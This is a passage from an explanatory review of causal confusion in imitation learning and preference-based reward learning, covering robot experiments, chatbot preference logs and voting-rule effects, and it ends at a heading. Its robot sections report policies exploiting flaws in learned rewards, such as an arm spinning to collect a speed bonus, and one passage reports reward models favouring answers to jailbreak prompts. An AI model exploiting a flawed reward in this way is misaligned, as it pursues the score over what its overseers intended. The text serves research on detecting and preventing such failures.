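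Whether imitation is still possible depends on what else the missing information affects. Zhang and colleagues proved that, given only a causal diagram, an imitator can match the expert's results if and only if some set Z of its available inputs meets this condition:

once Z is known, the action and the outcome have no connection except through the action's own effects

If the tail light affects both the driver's action and how well that action turns out, no such set exists in the example. If it affects only the action, the imitator only needs to copy how often the expert chose each action in each traffic situation. It won't act as the expert did at every moment, but its results will be equally good on average.

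Adding inputs can break this condition. In one test, the recording also showed when a car in the left lane braked. That car's driver responded to both the hidden tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome. A clone that used the left car's braking as a stand-in for the tail light therefore changed its behavior with the weather, which the expert had not done. On a measure where zero means no difference, its distribution of outcomes differed from the expert's by 0.2937, compared with 0.0018 for a clone that ignored the left car.

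When no suitable set of inputs exists, the log may still record an intermediate event through which the action has its whole effect on the outcome. The imitator may then be able to choose actions that make this event as common as it was for the expert. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the condition for exact imitation to tasks with many successive decisions.

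*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied these ideas to simulated robots in mazes, where an episode can last a thousand steps or more. In one task, a four-legged "ant" has to reach a goal in the wind. The expert observes which way the robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the causal diagram, the compass influences nothing else, so the method leaves it out and uses the robot's position, joints and speed.

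In tests with different wind, four standard imitation methods that used the compass never reached the goal in either of two mazes. Two new methods that ignored the compass succeeded in 84 and 91 percent of attempts in the medium maze, compared with 88 percent for the expert. In the large maze, they succeeded in 45 and 59 percent, compared with 56 percent for the expert. These methods aren't guaranteed to imitate the expert exactly, because the robot's true direction remains hidden, but the other inputs were evidently good enough. The task was harder with a simulated humanoid. In its medium maze, the new methods succeeded in 19 and 25 percent of attempts, compared with 34 percent for the expert.

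A network that relies on its brake light fails as soon as it drives, but the compass error stays hidden for longer. While the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, methods with and without the compass performed about equally well, and the compass sometimes helped, so trial runs would expose the error only if the wind changed.

Tagor and colleagues avoided the error with a causal diagram, which they could draw because they had built the wind and the compass themselves. To draw one for the highway recordings, someone would have to know that drivers respond to tail lights and that the drone had not recorded them.

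## Robot rewards that pass the test and fail in use

An imitator makes mistakes when it reaches situations that its expert avoided. The problem is worse for a reward model, because a policy trained on it searches for whatever behavior scores highest, including behavior absent from the training data. In 2022, Tien and colleagues published the first systematic study of causal confusion in learned rewards, documenting these failures and calling them reward misidentification.

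### Three tasks with known answers

The main experiment used three simulated tasks:

- reaching: an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target
- feeding: a robot arm brings food to a patient's mouth on a spoon
- itch scratching: a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm

Each simulator comes with a hand-written reward, which the researchers treated as the true preference. For reaching, this reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for forceful movements. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the time to produce clips of varying skill. The largest training set had 324 clips, which make 52,326 pairs. In each pair, they labeled the clip with the higher true reward as preferred, so the labels contained no human error.

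The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a small neural network to learn a reward from the pairs. They tested it on 1,770 pairs of new clips, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
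| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor results can also mean that policy training went badly, so Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. The failing policy scored higher than the successful one in every task. In feeding, the failing policy scored 277 under the learned reward and −27 under the true reward, while the successful policy scored 124 and 129. Policy training had found behavior that scored well under the learned reward, so the fault lay in the reward.

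### How a slight error takes over

The feeding robot's reward used the signed difference in position instead of the distance, so its score kept rising at a nearly constant rate as the spoon moved past the mouth. The scratching robot's reward had a similar error. It also favored movement in two arm joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles.

The reaching arm folded up and spun, even though the reward model had correctly ranked a clip of a folded arm below one of an arm at the target. In the training clips, speed was weakly correlated with reward, so the model had learned to give a small bonus for speed.

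An invented example shows why a small bonus is enough. Suppose the learned reward is

−(distance in centimeters) + 0.1 · speed

and the training clips have distances from 0 to 20 and speeds from 0 to 10. Speed then changes the score by at most 1 point and distance by up to 20, so the model ranks nearly all the pairs correctly. If the arm can spin at a speed of 500, it earns 50 points, far more than it could gain by reaching the target. A held-out test can't reveal this, because no test clip shows an arm moving that fast.

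The highway model in the earlier example relied on a strong correlation. Here a weak correlation caused the failure, because the policy could push speed far beyond its range in the data.

More data of the same kind helped substantially only in feeding. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, success was 6, 44 and 60 percent in feeding, but only 4, 5 and 10 percent in reaching, and it never exceeded 1.3 percent in scratching. The problem isn't universal, though. For a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was misleading with 780 pairs but roughly agreed with the true reward with the larger sets.

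### What made the rewards worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs and labels. In the reaching task, the angles and speeds of the joints do not affect the true reward. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, and the policy performed worse the more of them the researchers left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward depends on.

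Imperfect raters also made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated four kinds: one who chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, one who gave more weight to the end of a clip, one who skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and one who gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The first kind got fewer than 3 percent of the labels wrong. The rater who skipped poor pairs gave no wrong answers, but the model lost the comparisons that could have taught it which failures are worse. That model scored at least as well on the test as one trained on complete, perfect labels, but produced a far worse policy.

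To examine this more closely, the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. They used EPIC, a distance between rewards that depends on which situations the comparison covers. These are the results for feeding, where lower is better:

| Labels | Distance in the reward model's training data | Distance in situations reached during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
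| From a rater who sometimes errs | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely in the states the policy visited. Even an engineer who could check the two rewards against the true reward on the original clips would have picked the wrong one.

Performance suffered most when the reward model lacked information that affected people's choices. When the reward model for feeding had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4 percent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time, even without observing the food. The reward model needed this information because people's choices depended on where the food ended up.

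A reward model with all the relevant inputs led to 97 percent success in this experiment, compared with 60 percent in the main one. Network size may explain part of the difference, since Tien and colleagues found that larger reward networks helped with feeding on the largest dataset. Larger networks did not help consistently elsewhere, and in reaching, performance rose and then fell as the network grew.

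In the scratching task, a movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the skin near the itch, at some distance from its previous point of contact, and without pressing too hard. The reward model had all this information, but it did not learn the combination even with more data, a larger network or the distractors removed. Adding a single input that recorded whether a scratch had just occurred greatly improved performance. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns a few simple variables that correlate with reward throughout a clip, instead of a condition that involves many variables at once.

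### Keeping the policy close to the data

Because the failures occur in unfamiliar situations, Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the policy for leaving the reward model's training data, but the policy did even worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish situations in that data from those that policies reached later, used it to estimate the divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. None of the four multiples they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, so the policy could learn to exploit the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's.

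This doesn't show that every such penalty fails. The one used for language models compares the probabilities that two policies assign to the same response, so it doesn't depend on a classifier's estimate. Tien and colleagues expect that other versions could work.

The researchers also tried labeling the policy's own behavior. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten clips from the latest policy, compared these with one another and with the older clips, and briefly continued training the reward and the policy. The reward model's test error remained very low, but the robot still performed poorly. This is surprising because the new labels should have marked the exploits as bad. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and longer retraining in each round might have changed the outcome.

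### Choosing which recorded clips to compare

Someone with a fixed log can still choose which clips to ask people about. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to test whether choosing better questions reduces reward confusion. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Most good clips show the agent going straight to the goal and stopping there, so a model can learn to reward calm water. A policy trained on that reward can stand still anywhere, even away from the goal. In another task, the agent has to fetch a key, and most keys in the training data are yellow.

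Their method, IMPEC, keeps an ordered list of clips from best to worst and repeats these steps:

1. Sample several versions of the reward model that are plausible given the answers so far, and pick the clip whose place in the list would do most to narrow them down.
2. Ask a person to compare that clip with a few clips in the list until its place is clear.
3. Infer how it compares with every other clip in the list, and train on all these comparisons.

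The third step gets more labels from each answer. Sorting 30 clips this way takes at most 119 answers, and the finished order labels all 435 pairs. If one clip shows an agent standing still far from the goal, the model learns to rank it below every successful clip, even though the water is calm in all of them.

IMPEC and the ordinary method used the same number of comparisons, 300 or 600 depending on the task. IMPEC's average return was higher on all six tasks, but the difference was often not convincing. The probability of seeing such an advantage by chance was 0.01 on one task, between 0.08 and 0.10 on three, and above 0.25 on the other two. IMPEC mainly reduced the number of runs that failed completely, from 6 to 2 in a set of 25. Without the ordered list, choosing informative pairs was no better than choosing them at random, and the number of failures returned to 6. In a separate comparison,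 the ordinary method needed ten times as much data to be as consistent as IMPEC.

Chen and colleagues used simulated answers with little noise. With real people, one mistaken answer could put a clip in the wrong place and produce many wrong labels. The method also depends on overlap, so the log must include agents that stopped away from the goal.

### Asking which features mattered

A choice between two clips records which one the person preferred but not why. Suppose a robot is learning to pick up a box for storing toys, and every comparison shows it lifting either a large red box or a small blue one. People always prefer the large red box, so their choices fit a preference for size and a preference for red equally well. A one-sentence explanation from them would show which preference they had.

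In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two mushrooms and describe which features had mattered. Their method assumes that any feature a person leaves out was irrelevant to that choice, and it creates new training pairs by swapping those features between the two items while keeping the label. For the boxes, if a person mentions only size, the method adds a comparison that the original data lacked, in which the large box is blue, the small one is red, and the large one is still preferred.

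In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, reward models learned faster when people also gave these descriptions and said which mushroom was better on each feature. Participants who gave descriptions did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only chose between mushrooms. But the researchers had told all participants what made a mushroom tasty, so the study doesn't show how well people can explain their own tastes. The method also needs a list of features that a computer can swap, which is easy to get for a table of mushrooms with six properties but hard to get for a video of a robot.

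### Splitting the score along the stated reason

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that does not need such a list. The person chooses a clip and gives a reason in ordinary language, such as "because the cube is larger". ReCouPLe then trains the reward model to account for the choice using that reason.

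It represents three things as lists of numbers of equal length:

- φ(τ), a summary of clip τ, which a neural network learns to compute
- θ, a representation of the task description, such as "pick up the larger cube"
- ψ, a representation of the reason

A pretrained language model supplies θ and ψ and stays fixed. The reward is the dot product of φ(τ) and θ, which multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results:

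r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ

To find the part of the clip's summary that relates to the reason, ReCouPLe projects φ(τ) onto ψ, much as an object casts a shadow on a line. What remains is at right angles to ψ:

φ∥(τ) = [(φ(τ) · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)] ψ

φ⊥(τ) = φ(τ) − φ∥(τ)

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥(τ) = φ∥(τ) · θ and r⊥(τ) = φ⊥(τ) · θ, which add up to r(τ).

Suppose a person prefers clip A to clip B. The reason loss is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, computed from the reason's part of the reward alone:

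reason loss = −ln [ exp(r∥(A)) / (exp(r∥(A)) + exp(r∥(B))) ]

This pushes the model to explain the choice through the stated reason, but it doesn't stop the other part from favoring A as well. Hwang and colleagues therefore add one of two consistency constraints. The equality constraint pushes the two clips toward the same score on everything except the reason:

equality loss = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

The inequality constraint is looser. Write Δ∥ for r∥(A) − r∥(B) and Δ⊥ for r⊥(A) − r⊥(B). Then

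inequality loss = −ln [ exp(Δ∥) / (exp(Δ∥) + exp(Δ⊥)) ] + ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on r

This rewards the model for making the reason account for more of the difference between the clips than everything else does. It suits choices where the clips also differ in other ways that matter. A final penalty applies when r∥ makes up too large a share of the reward, to keep the model from ignoring the rest of the task.

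To see what the equality constraint does, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the first number in φ has come to measure size and the second redness.

| Clip | φ | r∥ (size) | r⊥ (color) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red cube | (2, 1) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Small blue cube | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Large blue cube | (2, −1) | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Small red cube | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

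The model correctly ranks the large red cube above the small cube in the first two clips, but when the colors are swapped, it prefers the small red cube. In the training pair, the color scores differ by 1.6, so the equality loss is 1.6², or 2.56. Training can reduce this loss to zero only by removing color's effect on the score. The large cube then scores 1.2 and the small one scores 0, whatever their colors.

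### Swapping the colors

Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with two cubes, where the robot has to handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. For the test, they swapped the colors. They generated 1,000 pairs of clips per task, with one clip in each pair showing the robot handling the larger cube and the other showing it handling the smaller, and attached the reason "the cube is larger" to every pair. The table gives the share of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, averaged over three training runs.

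| Method | Picking, training colors | Picking, swapped colors | Placing, swapped colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | .980 | .540 | .830 |
| Two tasks, no reasons | .953 | .600 | .820 |
| Two tasks, reasons as an additional score | .940 | .620 | .800 |
| Two tasks, ReCouPLe with equality constraint | .993 | .820 | .940 |
| Two tasks, ReCouPLe with inequality constraint | .967 | .633 | .807 |

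Every method passed the ordinary test. On swapped colors, the model trained on picking alone did little better than guessing, although its task description contained the words "the larger cube". The third method, adapted from Peng and colleagues, also trains the model to score clips on the reason but still lets color influence the reward. It did barely better than training without reasons. ReCouPLe without either consistency constraint also did poorly, averaging 73 percent accuracy on swapped colors, compared with 87 percent for the full method.

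The equality constraint worked best here because size was the only reason for any choice. Its advantage was less consistent when the researchers added pushing and pulling. Picking accuracy on swapped colors was then .773, compared with .707 without reasons, but pulling accuracy was .860, compared with .907 without reasons.

People wouldn't have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the pairs carried a reason, picking accuracy on swapped colors was still .783. It rose to .867 when the researchers replaced the single reason with 16 phrasings, including "object is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". Adding pairs also improved accuracy more when they came with reasons. With 2,000 pairs per task, accuracy reached .913, compared with .693 for a model trained on both tasks without reasons.

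### Images and background colors

In these tests, the model received each cube's size and color as separate numbers. Hwang and colleagues also trained models on camera images, where color is much easier to detect than size. A model trained on picking alone ranked only 16.7 percent of the swapped pairs correctly. Guessing would have achieved 50 percent, so this model had clearly learned to rely on color. When models were trained on picking and pushing together, accuracy stayed at 16.7 percent for training without reasons and rose to 70.7 percent with ReCouPLe's equality constraint. With four tasks, accuracy was 53.3 percent without reasons and 96 percent with either version of ReCouPLe.

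Another test used the color of the background. In a task where the robot pushes a puck to a goal, the better clips had a blue background and the worse ones a gray background. In a similar task with a wall in the way, the colors were reversed. The reasons varied from pair to pair, for example "pushes puck closer to goal" or "makes contact with puck sooner". These are the accuracies after the researchers swapped the backgrounds:

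| Method | Pushing | Pushing around a wall |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | .233 | .113 |
| Two tasks, no reasons | .367 | .227 |
| ReCouPLe, equality constraint | .713 | .760 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality constraint | .793 | .900 |

The looser constraint did better this time, as the researchers would expect when several reasons matter and the clips differ in more than one way.

In both sets of tests, the misleading correlation pointed in opposite directions in different tasks, which helped the network but may not happen in a real log. The language model that encodes "the cube is larger" has no access to the robot's data, and nothing in the formulas ties the reason's direction to actual size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could satisfy every part of the training objective by using that direction to represent redness. In the tests, the larger cube was red in one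 task and blue in another, and both tasks shared the same reason, so size was the simplest property that fit both. In driving logs, highways may go with aggressive driving in every city, and the model might still link a reviewer's comment that a car "followed too closely" to the highway.

When two features always occur together in the data, someone has to create cases where they don't. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes letting people change the scene, such as by moving an object, as well as correct the robot's motion. In its experiments, a method that learned only from corrected motions could not separate some features that occurred together. *CRED* (2026) automates part of this by searching for imagined environments where a comparison would reveal the most about what a person wants. Both need a simulator or a scene that someone can rearrange,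 so neither can repair an existing log.

### What real people and real robots add

ReCouPLe's experiments used no preferences or reasons from people. In the cube tasks, the reason was always correct. In the puck tasks, the researchers drew the reason at random from the components of the true reward, favoring those on which the preferred clip most outscored the other. Real people may give a reason that had little to do with their choice, or leave out one that seems too obvious to mention. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect, and that the method still needs testing on real robots.

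Studies with people have so far used short lists of known features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, considered someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. If the distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been busy keeping the cup upright. In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

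exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the data, so no number of demonstrations can separate indifference from inattention. The robot therefore looks for relevant features that varied more than they would under careful control, names them, and asks for new demonstrations. People who taught a real robot arm gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than without one.

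However, this check would miss the error in the feeding task, because a feature that stays nearly constant, such as the side the spoon approaches from, looks as if the teacher controlled it carefully.

*Asking Smarter Questions* replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated motions. The robot discards what it had learned about the neglected features, picks pairs of motions that differ on them, and can tell the person what to pay attention to. Twelve people answered ten such questions per task. Choosing the questions this way and explaining them each improved the learned reward, and doing both worked best. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation, although some disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several. The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features and told participants what the robot should achieve,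 so it did not test whether the robot can find the right questions to ask.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three current robot reward models with human judgments of real robots from *RoboArena*. The models' rankings agreed with people's on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking and placing, but on only 52 to 62 percent for using tools. In one recording, a robot poured some of the nuts beside the plate, and two of the models kept raising its score. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consists mainly of successes, in which progress toward the goal almost always coincides with doing the task well.

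The researchers then gave one of the models, which uses GPT-5, examples of failures without retraining it. Written summaries of the evaluators' comments barely helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those videos improved it by about 10 percent even on the hardest tasks. This suggests that a written description alone may not be enough for a model to recognize a failure, although the experiment did not test ReCouPLe, which trains a model on reasons.

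*RoboArena* collects written comments from its evaluators, but logs of ordinary behavior contain no stated reasons. A driver who leaves a short gap doesn't record why. A company could show logged clips to reviewers and collect their reasons for preferring one clip to another, and ReCouPLe's results suggest that reasons for a quarter of the comparisons might be enough. But the reviewers' reasons may differ from the driver's.

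## When users choose the prompts they judge

In chatbot logs, the person who asks a question often also picks the better of two answers, so there is no outside reviewer whose reasons might differ from the user's. But the user's aim then affects both what they ask and which answers they like, a problem that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say they were the first to address explicitly.

One example is a chatbot that serves medical experts and laypeople. Experts like jargon more than laypeople do, and they also ask more about niche topics, where answers tend to be full of jargon. A reward model trained on the pooled choices can learn that jargon improves answers to niche questions, when the pattern actually arises because experts ask most of those questions.

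The causal diagram contains the user's aim or background, C, and these arrows:

- C → prompt
- prompt → both answers
- prompt and answers → the rewards the user privately assigns to the answers
- C → those rewards
- rewards → recorded choice

C has the same role as road type in the highway example. If the company assigned prompts to users at random, the arrow from C to the prompt would disappear. Experts and laypeople would still disagree about jargon, but they would see the same mix of questions.

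Suppose half the users are experts, and experts write 90 percent of the niche questions. Experts prefer a jargon-filled answer to a plain one 80 percent of the time, and laypeople do so 20 percent of the time. Among niche questions in the log, users choose the jargon-filled answer in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of comparisons. If the questions were assigned to users at random, they would choose it in 50 percent.

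The 74 percent forecast is correct on average as long as the same people keep asking the same questions, but it is wrong for a layperson who asks a niche question and gets an answer that four in five laypeople would reject. If the chatbot became popular with laypeople who have rare diseases, the forecast would be wrong on average too.

### What has to be true of the log

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a prompt and its two answers like a treatment in a medical trial, with the user's choice as the outcome. They want to predict what users would choose if shown any prompt x with any answers y and y′. Under three conditions, a simple share from the log is enough:

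P(a user would choose y over y′, given x) = share who chose y among users who saw x, y and y′

The conditions are:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the user would make whenever they received those texts.
- No unobserved confounding: what users would choose is unrelated to which texts they happened to see.
- Overlap: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring.

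The medical chatbot example violates the condition on confounding. If the log records who is an expert, the company can analyze experts and laypeople separately, and the condition only has to hold within each group. But the overlap condition is then harder to meet, because each group must have some chance of seeing every combination.

Text can't satisfy overlap in the literal sense, because most prompts and answers occur only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore propose a weaker version. They assume that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of latent features, such as the prompt's topic and the answer's accuracy, tone or length. The data then only needs to contain every combination of features, because the model can predict choices about a new text from earlier texts with the same features.

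Even the weaker version can fail, because questions about work rarely get informal answers and complete answers are rarely short. The features also have to include everything that affects the reward, and in practice a network has to discover them without labels. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model may sometimes succeed without them, for instance when its data come from several environments.

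### How correlation uses up the useful examples

In the earlier UltraFeedback experiment, the more closely truthfulness and instruction-following went together in training, the worse the reward model did when the correlation was reversed. The reason is that most pairs don't reveal how the two qualities trade off. If one answer is better on both, any model that values both will rank the pair correctly. Only pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better reveal the weights. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

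1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The share of informative pairs is 50 percent at ρ = 0, 30 percent at 0.6 and 14 percent at 0.9. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, so the number of informative pairs falls from about 7,500 to about 2,150.

The reversed test consisted entirely of these harder pairs, which is why even the model trained on uncorrelated qualities scored about five points lower on it than on the ordinary test. More data of the same kind could eventually fix the problem at ρ = 0.9, because some informative pairs remain, but not if the correlation were perfect.

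### Helpful aims, harmless aims

To study confounding by the user's aim, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In one half, people mostly made ordinary requests and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they mostly tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the less harmful answer. The original data therefore don't show how someone concerned with harm would judge answers to an ordinary request.

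Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already supplied artificial labels for the missing combinations, using GPT-3.5 to judge prompts from each half of the mixture by the other half's standard. They did so because reward models trained on the original mixture could identify the type of prompt and apply the matching standard.

With both kinds of label available, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control how closely aims and prompts went together:

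ρ = P(prompt type matches the user's aim)

At ρ = 1, every user who cares about harm writes provocative prompts and every user who cares about helpfulness writes ordinary ones. At ρ = 0.5, the type of prompt is independent of the user's aim. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, divided equally between the aims. The models received the user's aim but not the prompt type.

They compared three designs, all of which started from the same language model's numerical summary of the prompt and answer:

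- The base model adds the aim to this summary and passes both through one network.
- The two-headed model first computes features without using the aim. It then passes them to one of two small networks, or heads, one for each aim.
- The adversarial model adds a third small network that tries to guess the aim from the features.

In the adversarial model, the guess stands in for the prompt type, which isn't in the data. The training objective is

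minimize over θ, w₀, w₁ and maximize over φ: L_R(θ, w₀, w₁) − λ · L_adv(θ, φ)

Here θ is the weights of the network that computes the features, w₀ and w₁ are the weights of the two heads, and φ is the weights of the guesser. L_R is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and L_adv is the guesser's error. Because of the minus sign, maximizing over φ makes the guesser as accurate as possible, while minimizing over θ favors features that make it fail. The number λ, which was 1 here, sets the weight on making the guesser fail relative to explaining the choices.

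The table shows accuracy on new comparisons. In mismatched comparisons, the prompt is a type that the other kind of user usually writes.

| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

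Model design clearly helps when training includes some mismatched examples. With 10 percent mismatched examples, the adversarial model did about as well as the base model with 30 percent. When aim and prompt type coincided completely, all three models stayed below 55 percent accuracy on mismatched prompts. The adversarial model did worst on these, although its own accuracy on matched prompts was at its highest.

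Some of the drop at ρ = 1 may be due to a change of labeler. The mismatched labels came from GPT-3.5, while the matched ones appear to be the original human choices, so the models at ρ = 1 were trained on neither mismatched prompts nor GPT-3.5's labels. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard as the people, it agreed with them only 63 percent of the time. Comparisons between designs at the same ρ don't have this problem.

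### Why a better network can't replace overlap

Suppose the harm-conscious users in the log asked only about weapons or fraud. One reward model might predict that these users prefer the more cautious answer to any question, while another might predict that they want caution about weapons but the most useful recipe. Both fit the log equally well. More generally, if a reward r(x, y, c) fits the data, it will fit just as well after adding any function that is zero on matched prompts and arbitrary on mismatched ones, so no amount of matched data can rule out the new reward.

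A network will still make some prediction about recipes, but the prediction comes from its design. The two-headed model, for example, assumes that, for a given aim, a feature has the same value whatever the prompt. That may be true, but a log without mismatched prompts can't confirm it. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, make the same point about biased measurements, where more data only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

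When adversarial training removes the prompt type from a model's features, it may also remove information about the task that the model needs to judge an answer. Similarly, the DriveDNA encoder could not discard information about the car without losing some information about the driver. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that design changes have inherent limits and recommend changing how developers collect data. For instance, developers could generate two answers that differ in just one feature and show them to different kinds of users.

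The experiment was also easier than real life in that the models were told each user's aim, which chatbot logs rarely record. Users could explain their choices, or developers could try to infer the aim from earlier conversations.

Without such information, analysts may still be able to calculate a range for each group's preference. Frauen and colleagues recommend this approach, called partial identification, for preference data that violate the usual assumptions. In the medical example, suppose the company knows from a survey that experts write 90 percent of niche questions, but not which ones, and observes that jargon wins 74 percent of the time on these questions. Experts must then choose jargon between 71 and 82 percent of the time, but the figure for laypeople could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

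### What happens when a model averages over unlike people

Assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding, but labelers would still disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs, including who the labeler is and which standard they are applying. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that hidden context also includes the labeler's state at the time, but presents this as a hypothesis to test, not a measured effect.

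A standard reward model has to give each answer one score, even if people disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it then ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

Borda count of a = average, over all options b, of P(a beats b)

Comparing an option with itself counts as one half. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common, which is unlikely in a log where the chatbot selects what to show.

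The following example uses numbers from their proof, with invented users and answers. People ask a chatbot about a drug, and the table shows how much each answer is worth to them. Everyone picks the answer worth more to them.

| Users | Technical answer | Plain explanation | "See a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (60%) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Most patients (30%) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Anxious patients (10%) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
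| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The technical answer beats each of the others 60 to 40 and has by far the highest average value. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57. The plain explanation loses to the technical answer but beats "see a doctor" 90 to 10, so its count is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60. The reward model therefore ranks the plain explanation first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these percentages gives the plain explanation a score about 0.15 above the technical answer's, which predicts that 54 percent of users prefer the plain explanation, when only 40 percent do.

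If the chatbot never offered "see a doctor", the technical answer would rank higher. So the ranking of two answers can depend on what else the chatbot tends to produce.

Users could also exploit the rule. If the clinicians falsely reported preferring "see a doctor" to the plain explanation, the plain explanation's count would fall to 0.40. "See a doctor" would rise to 0.53, and the clinicians' favorite would win with 0.57.

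Averaging the values instead would favor the technical answer, but choices don't reveal those values. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, B is better on average. If B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, A is better. Both cases produce a 50–50 split. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that weighting extreme preferences can be dangerous, since a small group with strong preferences could outweigh everyone else. The two methods agree when the hidden context adds the same kind of variation to every answer, but they can differ when people disagree much more about some answers than about others.

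Richer feedback can recover some of the information that choices leave out. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, reports a proof that identifying the mix of preferences in a varied population requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. For example, half the users in one population might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second population, half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, but the full rankings show that B is always in the middle in the first population and A is always in the middle in the second.

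Response time is another possible source of information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that adding it to pairwise choices makes the reward identifiable. People tend to decide faster when they feel strongly, so response time could separate the two cases with answer B. In a chatbot log, though, it would also depend on how long the answers took to read.

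### Scoring the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem by predicting a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates that the choices conflict. On HH-RLHF with the added labels, one version of their model attributed 47 percent of the variation in value to hidden context when the two standards were mixed, compared with 11 percent for helpfulness labels alone and 23 percent for harmlessness labels alone.

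They also used the distributions to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on both standards preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of these prompts. Another version of their model, which scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution, did so for 13 percent. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66 percent compared with 68.

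This caution suits harmful requests, where a wide spread is a warning sign, but it would be a poor way to choose among the answers about the drug. The worst value is 0 for the technical answer, 1 for the plain explanation and 2 for "see a doctor", so this method would select "see a doctor" even though it has the lowest average value. The distribution shows that people disagree, but it doesn't show which answer to give each person.

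### Giving the reward model the context

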